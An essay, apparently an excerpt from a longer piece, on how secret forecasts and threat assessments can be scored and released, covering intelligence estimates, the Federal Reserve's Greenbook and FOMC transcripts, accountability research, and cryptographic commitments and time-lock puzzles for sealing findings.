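Both the reports and the market also predicted too many events. Stastny and Lehner's figures imply that only 18 of the 99 events happened. A forecaster who answered 18% every time would have scored about 0.15, better than the market, though nobody could have known the 18% rate in advance. Of the 24 events that the reports seemed to rate about 70% likely, eight happened. Analysts write about dangers, most of which don't materialize. Policymakers should not treat a 70% warning from such a report as a 70% chance, even though they may prefer a false alarm to a missed attack.

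The evidence in a report was sometimes more useful than its conclusion. In 37 cases, readers moved their forecasts in the opposite direction from the one the report implied, and in 32 of these they ended up closer to the truth. If an agency released only its conclusions, outsiders could not use the evidence this way.

Mandel could challenge the result because he had the forecasts and outcomes as numbers. An agency could publish data like these long before it could safely release the reports. Outsiders would have to trust the agency to record the numbers honestly and include all of them.

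### The missile gap and Team B

The truth may take years to emerge even when a forecast is about something that can be counted. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. In early 1960 American agencies expected it to have 140 to 200 on launchers by the middle of 1961. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that year on closing this "missile gap". Then reconnaissance satellites photographed much of the Soviet Union, and in September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the true number was apparently four.

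The CIA released many of the main estimates in the 1990s. Historians can use them to trace how the agencies corrected an overestimate. They also show that the Air Force had argued for higher numbers, while the Army and Navy had argued for much lower ones. Historians still disagree about why. The Air Force wanted money for its missiles and bombers, but analysts also had to guess about a huge country they could barely see into.

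In the 1960s the agencies made the opposite mistake and underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would build. Conservative critics accused them of complacency, and in 1976 George H. W. Bush, then the CIA's director, allowed panels of outsiders to examine the agencies' secret evidence and write competing assessments. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the best-known panel, usually called Team B. The panel concluded that the agencies had badly underrated Soviet ambitions and that Soviet leaders were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.

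The government declassified Team B's report in 1992, which let critics check its specific claims. The report had suggested that the Soviets might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that. When the team found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that one might be in use anyway. Analysts later reasoned similarly about Iraq, deciding that its missing weapons must be well hidden. An internal CIA review in 1989 found that the intelligence agencies' own estimates had also exaggerated how fast the Soviets would modernize their forces, so on that point at least, Team B had pushed the analysts in the wrong direction.

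Pipes and other defenders reply that the team was mainly assessing Soviet strategy and was right about how Soviet generals thought about nuclear war. This argument has continued even after files were opened, because it is much easier to count bombers than to establish what a government intended.

### The Federal Reserve's Greenbook

Economists have had far more success scoring the Greenbook, the forecast that the Federal Reserve's staff prepared before each meeting on interest rates, typically eight times a year since the 1980s. It predicted inflation and economic growth about five or six quarters ahead. The Federal Reserve publishes each edition after about five years, which is probably the best example of a fixed embargo that leads to regular scoring by outsiders.

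Romer and Romer (2000), in *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, tested whether the staff knew anything about future inflation that private forecasters did not. They had described the test in a working paper, *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (1996). In simplified form, they estimated

$$\pi-C=\alpha+\beta(F-C)$$

where $\pi$ is actual inflation, $C$ is the private forecast, $F$ is the staff's forecast, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers estimated from the data. If $\beta$ is 0, the gap between the two forecasts gives no clue to the private forecaster's error. If $\beta$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0, inflation on average comes out where the staff predicted.

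They compared the staff with three sets of private forecasts, using data up to 1991. Beyond the current quarter, $\beta$ was typically between 1 and 1.5, and $\alpha$ was rarely distinguishable from zero. So when private forecasters expected 3% inflation and the staff expected 4%, inflation was on average about 4% or a little more. Anyone with both forecasts should have mostly ignored the private one.

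Later data were less flattering. D'Agostino and Whelan (2007), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, examined the forecasts from 1992 to 2001 and found that the staff's advantage survived only for inflation and only over a very short horizon. Beyond the current quarter, simply predicting that the economy would grow at its past average rate beat both the staff and the private forecasters. (Whelan had once worked on the staff's price forecasts.)

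D'Agostino and Whelan suggest that the staff's confidential forecasts were originally better partly because the staff knew how much inflation the Federal Reserve would tolerate, which the Fed kept secret. In the 1990s the Fed became more open about its decisions and more credible in fighting inflation, so outsiders could work this out for themselves.

Economists still disagree about the Federal Reserve staff's lead over private forecasters. *Revisiting the Greenbook's Relative Forecasting Performance* (Hubert 2014) covers a longer period and finds that the staff still led on inflation but not on growth. Hubert agrees that the lead seems to be shrinking but finds it larger at long horizons, where D'Agostino and Whelan thought it had disappeared.

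The embargo also delayed the evaluations. When Romer and Romer published their article in 2000, their data were nine years old, and the staff had already lost much of the advantage the article described. A reader who relied on the article to judge the staff's current forecasts would have trusted them too much.

### What biological threat assessments lack

Eight Greenbooks a year, each predicting inflation and growth for at least five quarters, contain at least 80 numerical forecasts. Many of these overlap, but a few years' worth are enough for a statistical test. The Commerce Department publishes the outcomes well before the embargo ends, so the forecasts can be scored against figures the Federal Reserve did not produce. Private firms forecast the same quantities, so economists can test whether the secret forecasts were more accurate than the public ones.

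An intelligence agency may assess a country's biological weapons program only once every few years, usually in words rather than as numerical probabilities. The country will try to hide the truth, which may emerge only through a defector or a revolution. Outsiders rarely publish a comparable probability, so it is hard to tell whether even a correct assessment was better than an informed person's guess.

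Forecasts of rare attacks are especially hard to score. Suppose one agency puts the chance of a major biological attack at 1% a year and another puts it at 3%. The chance of 25 years without an attack is $0.99^{25}$, or about 78%, if the first agency is right, and $0.97^{25}$, or about 47%, if the second is. A critic who read both assessments after 25 years without an attack would therefore have only weak evidence in favor of the first, even though the second agency's estimate was three times as high.

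Other biological questions are much easier to score. Outbreaks of ordinary diseases, for example, are common, and health authorities report them. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* found that the probabilities a crowd gave for disease events typically differed from the actual frequencies by only about 4 to 7 percentage points.

An agency could therefore add smaller forecasts to each secret assessment, much as Stastny and Lehner turned long reports into dated questions. Its analysts might estimate the chance that a government will let inspectors into a suspected site by the end of next year, and an AI developer's biosecurity team might estimate the chance that an outside trial will find that novices complete twice as many steps with its model as without it. These forecasts would resolve while the analysts were still in their jobs, and the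 agency or company could publish the scores before it released the assessment. Good scores would be a reason to take the analysts' other judgements more seriously, although analysts could correctly predict that inspectors will enter a site and still be wrong about what they will find there.

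## Do assessors judge better when they know their work will be reviewed?

Publishing scores or opening files could also change how analysts write their next assessment. Economists study such reactions with models of "career concerns", in which experts' future jobs and standing depend on how competent outsiders think they are. The models predict that publicity has two opposite effects. The discipline effect makes experts take more care, as advocates of release hope. The conformity effect makes them avoid dissent and risky opinions, because an expert who is wrong alone looks worse than one who is wrong with everyone else.

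*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017), a study of the committee that sets American interest rates, describes the theory behind two effects of publicity, discipline and conformity. In the standard model of discipline, people work harder when outsiders can see more clearly what they produce. Newcomers react most, because outsiders know little about them and one performance can change their reputation. In the theory of conformity, experts who are unsure of their own ability tend to follow the group, but experts who know how good they are may take unexpected positions to look clever. Publicity strengthens whichever of these tendencies is already present.

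### When seeing the judgement makes it worse

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes learning whether an expert was right from learning what the expert recommended, and shows that learning the recommendation can do harm. The numbers in his abstract example fit a simple intelligence problem.

Suppose a foreign laboratory is equally likely to be making weapons or to be harmless. The analyst assessing it is equally likely to be good or bad at the job, and doesn't know which. A bad analyst's evidence is no better than a coin flip. A good analyst always recognizes a weapons laboratory but does no better than a coin flip on a harmless one.

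If outsiders learn only whether the analyst was right, the analyst's best course is to report what the evidence suggests. The report is then right five times in eight. A correct report raises the outsiders' probability that the analyst is good from 1/2 to 3/5, and a wrong one lowers it to 1/3. (Prat prints 2/5 for the wrong report, but Bayes' rule gives 1/3.)

Now suppose outsiders learn both what the analyst reported and what the laboratory was doing. If they expect honest reports, they will judge the analyst as follows.

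| Analyst's report | Probability that the analyst is good, if the laboratory made weapons | Probability that the analyst is good, if it was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| "Weapons" | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| "Harmless" | 0 | 1/2 |

An analyst who reports "weapons" never looks worse than one who reports "harmless", and looks much better if the laboratory did make weapons. Analysts will therefore report "weapons" even when their evidence points to a harmless laboratory. Once every analyst does this, the reports are right only half the time, and outsiders learn nothing from them about the laboratory or the analyst.

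In Prat's model, honest reporting breaks down only when an expert's ability matters much more in one situation than in the other. If good analysts could also correctly clear at least 75% of harmless laboratories, honest reporting would still be possible. Threat assessment may be closer to the case where it breaks down, since people remember the analyst who missed a weapons program and seldom notice the one who correctly found nothing.

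Prat also finds that only the fear of being caught in an error restrains conformity. Publishing a judgement before anyone can check it removes that fear. In the example, outsiders who saw only the report would put the chance that the analyst is good at 3/5 if the report was "weapons" and 1/3 if it was "harmless". He therefore argues that the public should not see a decision before its consequences. Sweden's freedom of information law, for example, keeps the internal recommendations behind a decision confidential until officials have carried it out.

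For secret assessments, this is a reason to release the document only after the facts are known, and to publish scores averaged over many judgements. An average shows how often an analyst was right without revealing each judgement. A score for a single judgement would let anyone who later learned the truth work out what the analyst had said.

### The transcripts members thought were gone

An accident at the Federal Reserve let economists test these theories on real officials. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) has 19 members when every seat is full: seven governors in Washington and the 12 presidents of regional banks. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over them, but they also typed a nearly word-for-word transcript and kept a copy.

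Most members learned of the transcripts during a conference call on October 15, 1993, when Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. Chairman Alan Greenspan was at first evasive about the transcripts with the House Banking Committee. He argued that publication would stifle debate and leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Naked Capitalism's *Did FOMC Transparency Lead to Overly Low Interest Rates?* (2008) notes that he expected this damage even with a five-year delay. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years. In February 1995, it formally extended the policy to future meetings, though members had considered this very likely since late 1993.

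Researchers can therefore compare how the same people spoke when they thought their words were private and when they expected publication. The change came from outside and surprised nearly everyone, so it was not a response to problems the committee had noticed in its own debates. Four members had found out about the transcripts earlier, but when Hansen and his colleagues excluded those four, their estimated effects tended to be larger.

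*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) used this change to look for conformity, by examining whether members spoke against the interest rate that Greenspan proposed. Formal votes would have been a poor measure, because members who disagreed usually voted with him. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) found that in meetings from 1970 to 2008, 22% of spoken recommendations differed from the final decision, but only 7% of votes did. Meade (2005) mentions a similar gap at the Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where justices dissented in 40% of private conference votes and 9% of official decisions. A disclosure rule that covered only final decisions would miss most of this disagreement.

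Meade and Stasavage found that members were less likely to challenge Greenspan aloud after 1993, even after accounting for economic conditions and the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts. In a column for VoxEU, an economics website, they added that prepared statements had replaced many of the interruptions and off-the-cuff remarks. They thought publicity might have allowed Greenspan's views to dominate.

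But comparing averages before and after 1993 can't rule out other explanations. The economy changed, and President Clinton appointed governors with more academic backgrounds. Members may have had less to disagree about.

### Newcomers and veterans

Hansen and his colleagues tried to separate the effect of publicity from other influences by comparing members with different amounts of experience. If publicity changes behavior through career concerns, it should affect newcomers more than veterans, whereas a recession or a new fashion in economics should affect both groups.

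They also measured more than dissent, using a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Each topic is a set of probabilities over words, and each statement is a mixture of topics. They chose 40 topics, some of which were easy to recognize, such as inflation, trade and commodity prices. They used Meade's record of spoken dissent to pick out the topics that predicted disagreement with Greenspan. From those topics they calculated how wide a range each member covered, how closely members followed the rest of the committee, and how likely each was to agree with Greenspan.

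They analyzed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members presented views on the economy that they had spent weeks preparing. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded. The researchers expected discipline to show mainly in the first part and conformity in the second.

After 1993, members used on average 30% more words in the policy discussion, but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. They cited 45% more numbers in that discussion and 53% more in the discussion of the economy. The meetings had apparently become a series of longer, more technical speeches. Some of the change may come from the transcripts, which staff began to edit lightly after 1993, possibly removing short interjections.

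For the comparison by experience, the researchers estimated

$$y_{it}=\alpha_i+\delta_t+\eta E_{it}+\phi\,T_tE_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is some measure of how member $i$ spoke at meeting $t$, $E_{it}$ is the member's years at the Federal Reserve, and $T_t$ is 1 once members knew about the transcripts and 0 before. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for each member's habits, $\delta_t$ for anything that affected everyone at a meeting, and $\eta$ for the ordinary effect of experience. The important number is $\phi$, which measures how much that effect changed after 1993, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is whatever remains unexplained.

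The researchers convert $\phi$ into a "rookie effect", which is how much more a newcomer's behavior changed than that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve, as a percentage of the average before November 1993. In the discussion of the economy, for example, newcomers' use of numbers rose by about four per meeting relative to veterans, which is about half the earlier average of about eight.

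| Change in newcomers relative to veterans | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +48% | +78% |
| Time on data-related topics | +24% | +6% (not significant) |
| Statements | −6% (not significant) | −34% |
| Questions | −3% (not significant) | −52% |
| Concentration on a few topics | −5% (not significant) | +9% |
| Predicted probability of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% |

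Newcomers seem to have prepared more for the first discussion and withdrawn from the second. In the first, what they said also overlapped less with what their colleagues said, which suggests that they were bringing in new information.

The evidence for either effect is weaker than the table suggests. As a check, Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, when nothing had happened to the transcripts. The rookie effect on numbers cited in the first discussion was 47.5%, almost the same as the 48% found with the real date. The 47.5% estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and they treat it as noise, but it makes the 48% hard to rely on. The other signs of discipline hold up better, because with the false date the effects on data-related topics in the first discussion and on numbers in the second were both negative.

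The evidence on dissent is also mixed. When the researchers applied their comparison to the original record of spoken dissent, newcomers became more agreeable than veterans, but the difference was not statistically significant. But Iaryczower and colleagues confirm the average decline over a longer period, estimating that governors' disagreement with the chairman fell by about 10 percentage points, from 29%, while the presidents' fell by only 2 to 4 points.

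### Which effect was stronger?

If newcomers had more to say but were less willing to say it, the other members might have ended up with either more information or less. Hansen and his colleagues tried to find out which by measuring influence. They assumed that when a member says something informative, others will later talk about the same topics.

Their influence score works much like PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, in which a link from an important page counts for more. In simplified notation, member $i$'s influence is

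$$w_i=\sum_j W_{ij}w_j$$

where $W_{ij}$ measures how closely member $j$'s later topics resemble member $i$'s earlier ones, scaled so that the values for each later speaker add up to 1. Members score highly if influential colleagues take up their topics. The researchers calculated this within meetings, from the discussion of the economy to the discussion of policy, and between the policy discussions of successive meetings.

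After 1993, newcomers' influence relative to that of veterans rose by 2% to 7% within meetings and by 1% to 6% across meetings, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan rose by 2% to 12% across meetings. The researchers conclude that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect, and probably stronger.

The results across meetings only weakly support this, because conformity could also produce them. Committees often discuss the same topics from one meeting to the next. If newcomers began to copy their colleagues' topics in the policy discussion, they would also resemble what those colleagues said at the next meeting, and the score would count this as influence. Conformity is a less likely explanation for the results within meetings, because newcomers became less like their colleagues in the discussion of the economy. But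 the increases in influence within meetings were small, and only one of the three similarity measures gave even marginal evidence that newcomers gained influence on Greenspan.

Neither this study nor the one by Meade and Stasavage measures accuracy. Members could have cited more statistics and still misjudged inflation, or challenged Greenspan less often because he was right. Hansen and his colleagues acknowledge their results do not show that monetary policy improved. Economists have scored the Greenbook forecasts, but the committee's staff, not its members, wrote them.

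Iaryczower and his colleagues estimate accuracy with a statistical model of 5,570 recommendations. A recommendation counts as correct if the member favored whichever the economy needed, lower or higher rates. They estimate that publicity made correct recommendations more likely overall and in recessions, but less likely in booms. They argue that this happened because members who expected publication suppressed their usual leanings toward high or low rates to look competent and unbiased.

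This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring accuracy, but what counts as "correct" depends heavily on the model. There is no record of which policy the economy needed at each meeting, so the researchers infer it partly from the members' own recommendations and assume that some members are experts who always know the right policy. A squared error calculated from a forecast and a published inflation rate depends much less on assumptions.

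They also found that regional presidents responded more to local conditions after 1993. The estimated chance that a typical president would disagree with the chairman fell from 29% when unemployment in the president's region was 3 points below the national average to about zero when it was just over 3 points above. Before 1993 there was no clear pattern. The presidents may have been speaking partly to audiences in their own regions, so publicity can distort judgement without making everyone agree.

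### Experiments on accountability

Psychologists can measure accuracy more directly by giving people questions with known answers and telling some of them that they will have to justify their judgements. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed these experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under particular conditions. A rule releasing assessments after 25 years would meet some of those conditions.

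| Condition | Would a 25-year rule meet it? |
|---|---|
| People learn of the review before forming an opinion | Yes, if the rule is already in force |
| They don't know what the reviewer thinks | Mostly, because some future critics are still children |
| The reviewer cares about accuracy | Sometimes, though a hostile politician may only want someone to blame |
| The reviewer examines how they reasoned | Only if the evidence and drafts come out too |
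| The reviewer is reasonably well informed | It depends on the redactions |
| The reviewer has a legitimate reason to ask | Usually |

It matters that assessors don't know the reviewer's opinions, because people who know what their audience wants to hear tend to shift toward it. A long embargo helps, since an analyst can guess what this year's congressional committee wants but not what historians will think in 2051. People who have already committed themselves to a judgment tend instead to look for arguments to defend it.

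More careful thinking can also make a judgement worse. In a 1989 experiment, Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict students' grades from some useful facts and some irrelevant ones. Those who had to justify their predictions gave more weight to both. An intelligence analyst who expects critics could similarly give too much weight to a weak report for fear of seeming to ignore it.

In earlier experiments, people had generally judged better when held accountable for how they reasoned (process accountability) than when rewarded for being right (outcome accountability). Welton Chang and his colleagues tested both in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017). They randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to process accountability, outcome accountability, both, or neither.

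The accountable forecasters were more accurate than the others. Those held accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those held accountable for process, and their advantage grew during the tournament. But forecasters held accountable for process shared knowledge more effectively, which improved the accuracy of others who saw it. Forecasters held accountable for both were more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge better than the outcome group.

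The growing advantage suggests that the forecasters were learning from their results, which was possible because many questions resolved within months. An analyst whose assessment stays secret for 25 years gets no such feedback. The experiment therefore supports scoring short-term forecasts soon after they resolve more strongly than it supports setting a distant release date. The participants also risked little by being wrong, whereas an analyst could lose a promotion.

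### Would secret assessors react the same way?

The Federal Reserve's delay was five years, so many members could expect to still be working when their words appeared. The wait is much longer for most classified assessments, which fall under the 25-year rule. If an analyst values the future 5% less for each year of delay, praise or blame five years away counts 77% as much as it would today, and at 25 years it counts 28% as much. The 28% figure assumes that the analyst will care as much in retirement. Someone who writes an assessment at 28 would be 53 when it opened, perhaps with a decade of work left, so the rule might still influence the youngest analysts, though they would have the least power over what the final document says.

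A delay this long should weaken both conformity and discipline. Greenspan's objection to publication after five years would be much less convincing if the delay were 30 years, as the European Central Bank once planned for its minutes. The 1993 experiment can't show how much of either effect would survive a longer delay, because every transcript had the same five-year lag.

Another difference is that the FOMC transcripts name each speaker, while a National Intelligence Estimate is the joint work of several agencies, and officials often black out analysts' names before releasing a document. If nobody can tell who wrote a judgement, it can hardly affect the writer's reputation. Iaryczower and his colleagues find some support for this. In their model, concern for reputation had little effect on whether committee members made correct recommendations when outsiders saw only the committee's decision,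 but a substantial effect when outsiders could see what each member said.

Anonymity would protect dissenters from blame, but it would also deny them credit when they turned out to be right. An agency could avoid this by recording each analyst's scores under a private code. Managers could then reward good forecasters without revealing their names to the public. In a small division, though, colleagues would probably guess who was who.

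Joint authorship may also encourage a different kind of conformity. If competent people tend to reach the same conclusion, disagreement makes a group look incompetent. Agencies that expect outsiders to read their joint assessment therefore have a reason to remove dissent from it, even if it names no individual author.

Analysts also face unequal penalties for different mistakes. A missed attack can lead to a public inquiry, while a false alarm usually brings less trouble (Iraq was an exception). Suppose an analyst believes that the probability of a threat is $p$, writes $f$, and expects critics to penalize squared error but to weight a missed threat by $M$ and a false alarm by $F$. The expected penalty is

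$$Mp(1-f)^2+F(1-p)f^2$$

and it is lowest when

$$f=\frac{Mp}{Mp+F(1-p)}.$$

If the two weights are equal, the analyst does best by writing $p$, as with the ordinary Brier score. If critics treat a missed threat as nine times as bad as a false alarm, an analyst who believes the probability is 10% does best by writing 50%. The American intelligence reports that Stastny and Lehner scored predicted too many events. Such pressure would produce that pattern, though there could be other reasons for it.

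Scheduled release would make this worse if future readers were mostly looking for missed warnings. An agency could reduce the problem by announcing a symmetrical scoring rule in advance and publishing scores for all its forecasts, including the false alarms, though newspapers could still concentrate on the one attack that analysts had called unlikely.

At an AI developer, the immediate commercial pressure may instead be to reassure, because a warning about biological risk can delay a product. Expected criticism for missed dangers might offset some of that pressure, but it is impossible to know in advance whether it would offset too little or too much.

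### Would officials write less down?

Opponents of release often argue that officials will avoid writing down anything embarrassing. The American Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in 1974, though it still ordered President Nixon to hand over his White House tapes. According to Prat, the court reasoned that people who expect publicity may "temper candor with a concern for appearances".

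The FOMC transcripts are some evidence against the strongest form of the claim, since members used more words after 1993. But the committee kept taping its meetings, so members couldn't keep their remarks off the record, whereas an intelligence analyst can decide not to send an email.

Some economists suspect that members moved the real debate into private conversations before the meetings. An open-government policy discourages informal meetings of the whole committee, but not conversations between two members. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan visited each governor during the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning.

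Hansen and his colleagues tested whether these conversations explained their results by leaving out the governors, who worked in the same buildings as Greenspan. The effects became stronger, so his visits probably didn't produce the differences they found, though private discussions may still have changed. The committee held 27 official conference calls in the four years before November 1993 and eight in the four years after. Five of the earlier calls were about the transcripts themselves. The drop could mean that members were avoiding recorded discussions, or only that fewer emergencies arose.

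Britain offers a more direct test, because its Freedom of Information Act has let people request government papers since 2005. Tony Blair, whose government passed the act, later called it a mistake and argued that leaders need to discuss difficult questions in confidence. But researchers at University College London, led by Robert Hazell, reported in 2010 that they found little evidence that officials kept worse records because of the act. In 2012, a parliamentary committee heard former ministers and senior officials complain of such an effect, but could not say with any certainty whether it existed.

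Whether the British act discourages officials from keeping records is hard to settle, because a note that nobody wrote leaves no trace. Officials may deny avoiding records because doing so looks improper, and ministers who dislike the act have a reason to exaggerate its harm. Officials also need records to do their jobs and defend themselves when something goes wrong. A request under the act can lead to release within weeks, so if it has had little effect on record-keeping, a 25-year rule would probably have even less.

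Secrecy doesn't guarantee a candid record either. The officials who doubted the Iraqi informant Curveball had no reason to expect publication within three years, yet they softened their warnings when they wrote them down. They seem to have worried more about readers inside the government than about historians.

The Bank of England has tried to get the benefits of publicity without damaging discussion. When Hansen and colleagues described its practice, its policy committee debated freely on one day and read out prepared statements on another. In 2015 the bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, after eight years. An intelligence agency could promise to release each analyst's final probability and reasons while keeping early discussions secret. This would probably preserve candor, but critics of the Iraq assessment learned the most from messages that such a rule might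 have kept secret. The agency could partly make up for this by requiring analysts who still disagreed to put their objections in the final document.

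## How can a withheld finding be sealed so that it cannot be rewritten later?

A promise to publish an analyst's probability and reasons in eight years does little good if someone can edit them in the meantime. The AI company's team in the earlier example could change its 90% to 60% once the trial had found no uplift, and critics would have to trust the company about which number came first. A cryptographic commitment lets critics check that nothing was changed, and any laptop can produce one in a fraction of a second.

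### Hash, publish, reveal

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces 256 bits, which programmers usually write as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but even a small change to the file gives a completely different one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

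With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work backward from a hash to a file that produces it (preimage resistance) or find two different files with the same hash (collision resistance). The team can use such a function to seal its memo in five steps.

1. It writes the finding, $m$, in its final form.
2. It generates a nonce, $r$, which is a random number 256 bits long.
3. It computes $c=H(r\,\|\,m)$, where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means that the finding follows directly after the nonce.
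4. It publishes $c$ and keeps $r$ and $m$ secret.
5. On the release date it publishes $r$ and $m$, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with $c$.

If someone has changed 90% to 60%, the hashes will not match.

Cryptographers want a commitment to be hiding and binding. Hiding means readers can learn nothing about the finding from $c$ before the team opens it. This relies on preimage resistance and on a secret that is hard to guess. It also requires that the hash not leak part of its input, which a function can do even if it is hard to reverse, but cryptographers know of no such leak in SHA-256. Binding means the team cannot open $c$ as a different finding, and it relies on collision resistance. A team that could find collisions could write a reassuring memo and an alarming one with the same hash, publish the hash, and later open whichever memo turned out to be right.

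Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, treat collision resistance as the same thing as second-preimage resistance, the difficulty of finding another file that matches a given one. The difference matters here because a cheat gets to choose both files. With a 256-bit hash, finding any matching pair by brute force takes about $2^{128}$ attempts, while matching a given file takes about $2^{256}$. (For the same reason, a room of 23 people probably contains two who share a birthday, but probably nobody who shares yours.)

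Both numbers are impractically large, but researchers sometimes find shortcuts. In 2017 a team produced two PDF documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function, as cryptographers had expected for years. Such a discovery does limited damage to a long embargo, because the team that sealed its finding has already published the hash. To cheat, it would need a second file that matches that particular hash, which is harder than making any two files match. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several hash functions, so that a cheat would have to break all of them, and resealing old declarations if doubts arise about a function.

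Carelessness is probably a bigger risk than a mathematical weakness in the hash. If an archivist opens the memo in a newer word processor and saves it, the program may alter hidden parts of the file. The hash will then no longer match, and an honest team will look as if it rewrote its finding. Losing the nonce has the same effect.

### Guessing and selective opening

If the company seals only a "yes" or "no" to the question of whether its model gives novices substantial uplift, and leaves out the nonce, a journalist can hash both words and see which one matches. If it seals a longer memo in a standard form where only the probability changes, the journalist needs to try just 101 versions, from 0% to 100%. With a nonce, the journalist would also have to guess a number with about $10^{77}$ possible values. The team needs a fresh nonce for every commitment, because opening one reveals its nonce.

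A nonce does not stop the team from cheating. Suppose the team wants to look good at predicting the results of ten trials, each of which will end in yes or no. It seals a separate prediction for each of the $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible combinations of results. After the trials finish, it opens the one with ten correct predictions and deletes the rest. The hash matches and the date is genuine, but the team has shown no skill.

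A team could seal all 1,024 possible sets of predictions for ten yes-or-no trials, then open only the set that proved correct. A public register prevents this if it lists every commitment with its owner and due date, and if each one that stays closed counts against the owner. Readers would then see 1,024 entries for ten trials. If the team opened them all, exactly half of its 10,240 predictions would be correct. Its Brier score would be 0.5, twice the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time.

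The register has to tie entries to real organizations, or the team could spread its guesses among a dozen invented names. It must also stop owners from removing entries. In Philippe and colleagues' scheme, each party digitally signs every new commitment together with a hash of its previous one. The signature prevents the party from denying the commitment, and the chain binds the party to its "entire history", because deleting an old entry would break every link after it. A party could still keep two chains and show them to different audiences, so everyone needs to see the same copy. The AI developer Anthropic has published a ledger of commitments to findings that it withheld.

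A register might have helped with the Iraqi trailers. If the government had registered every report on them, outsiders would have known that the technical team had filed one, though not what it concluded. Agencies would probably object that even the number of entries reveals something. For example, twenty new commitments in the week after a company tests a model would suggest that the testers had found something.

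### Proving the date

The team could add a hash to its own website after the trial and claim that it had been there for years. Haber and Stornetta (1991), researchers at the telephone research company Bellcore, designed a time-stamping service to prevent this. It was meant to make backdating or postdating a document infeasible, even if the service colluded. The service would never see the document.

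Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) set out two principles for proving when a document was written. To prove that it existed before a certain moment, its owner must use it to cause an event that others can observe, such as the printing of its hash in a newspaper. To prove that it was written after a certain moment, the owner must include something nobody could have predicted, such as that day's closing share prices. A forecaster mainly needs the first kind of proof, to show that the forecast came before the outcome. The second would stop a company from presenting a three-year-old assessment as a new one.

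Printing a hash for every document would be expensive, so the 1992 paper proposed combining hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one value remained. That value depends on every document in the batch, so one printed line can date thousands of them. By 1994 the project planned to complete more than one batch a minute, according to an email that May (1994) quoted.

Mike Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* later described a collusion attack on the 1991 scheme, so it seems wiser to rely on wide publication than on the service's honesty. In *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, Haber and Stornetta acknowledge that the method depends on certain hash values staying available. Library copies of a newspaper would be enough for a 25-year embargo, as would a public ledger such as Bitcoin's, if it lasts that long. Thousands of computers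 keep copies of that ledger, and altering an old entry would mean redoing an enormous amount of computation. Bitcoin's recorded times can be off by an hour or two, which hardly matters for an assessment embargoed for several years.

### Making release hard to block

A commitment stays closed if the company refuses to reveal the memo and the nonce. The company can give up the option to refuse by publishing the whole memo in encrypted form and arranging for the key to become available later.

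Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, hid the key behind a long calculation that extra computers cannot speed up. The company picks two large secret prime numbers, $p$ and $q$, and publishes their product $n$, a starting number $a$ and a number of steps $t$. A solver squares $a$, keeps the remainder after dividing by $n$, squares that, and continues until reaching

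$$a^{2^t} \bmod n.$$

Each step needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. The company can take a shortcut because it knows $p$ and $q$. It finds the remainder of $2^t$ divided by $(p-1)(q-1)$ and uses that as the exponent.

If $p=7$, $q=11$, $a=2$ and $t=10$, then $n=77$. The solver must square ten times, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The company divides $2^{10}=1{,}024$ by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes $2^4=16$ at once. It adds 16 to the key, publishes the sum and erases the primes. In practice the primes are hundreds of digits long, so nobody else can find the shortcut in a reasonable time.

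To open one of these puzzles on time, somebody has to keep a computer working on it without a break. If nobody starts a ten-year puzzle for five years, it will open after about fifteen. Computers also differ in speed, so the company can only set the date roughly. Rivest and colleagues thought the method might suit delays of less than a month.

Rivest nevertheless set a much longer puzzle in 1999, to mark the 35th anniversary of MIT's computer science laboratory. It required about 80 trillion squarings, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019). He expected it to last 35 years, but it lasted 20. Rivest reports in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019) that Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved it on April 15, 2019, after running ordinary software for three years and three months. A team using specialized chips finished in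 May after only two months.

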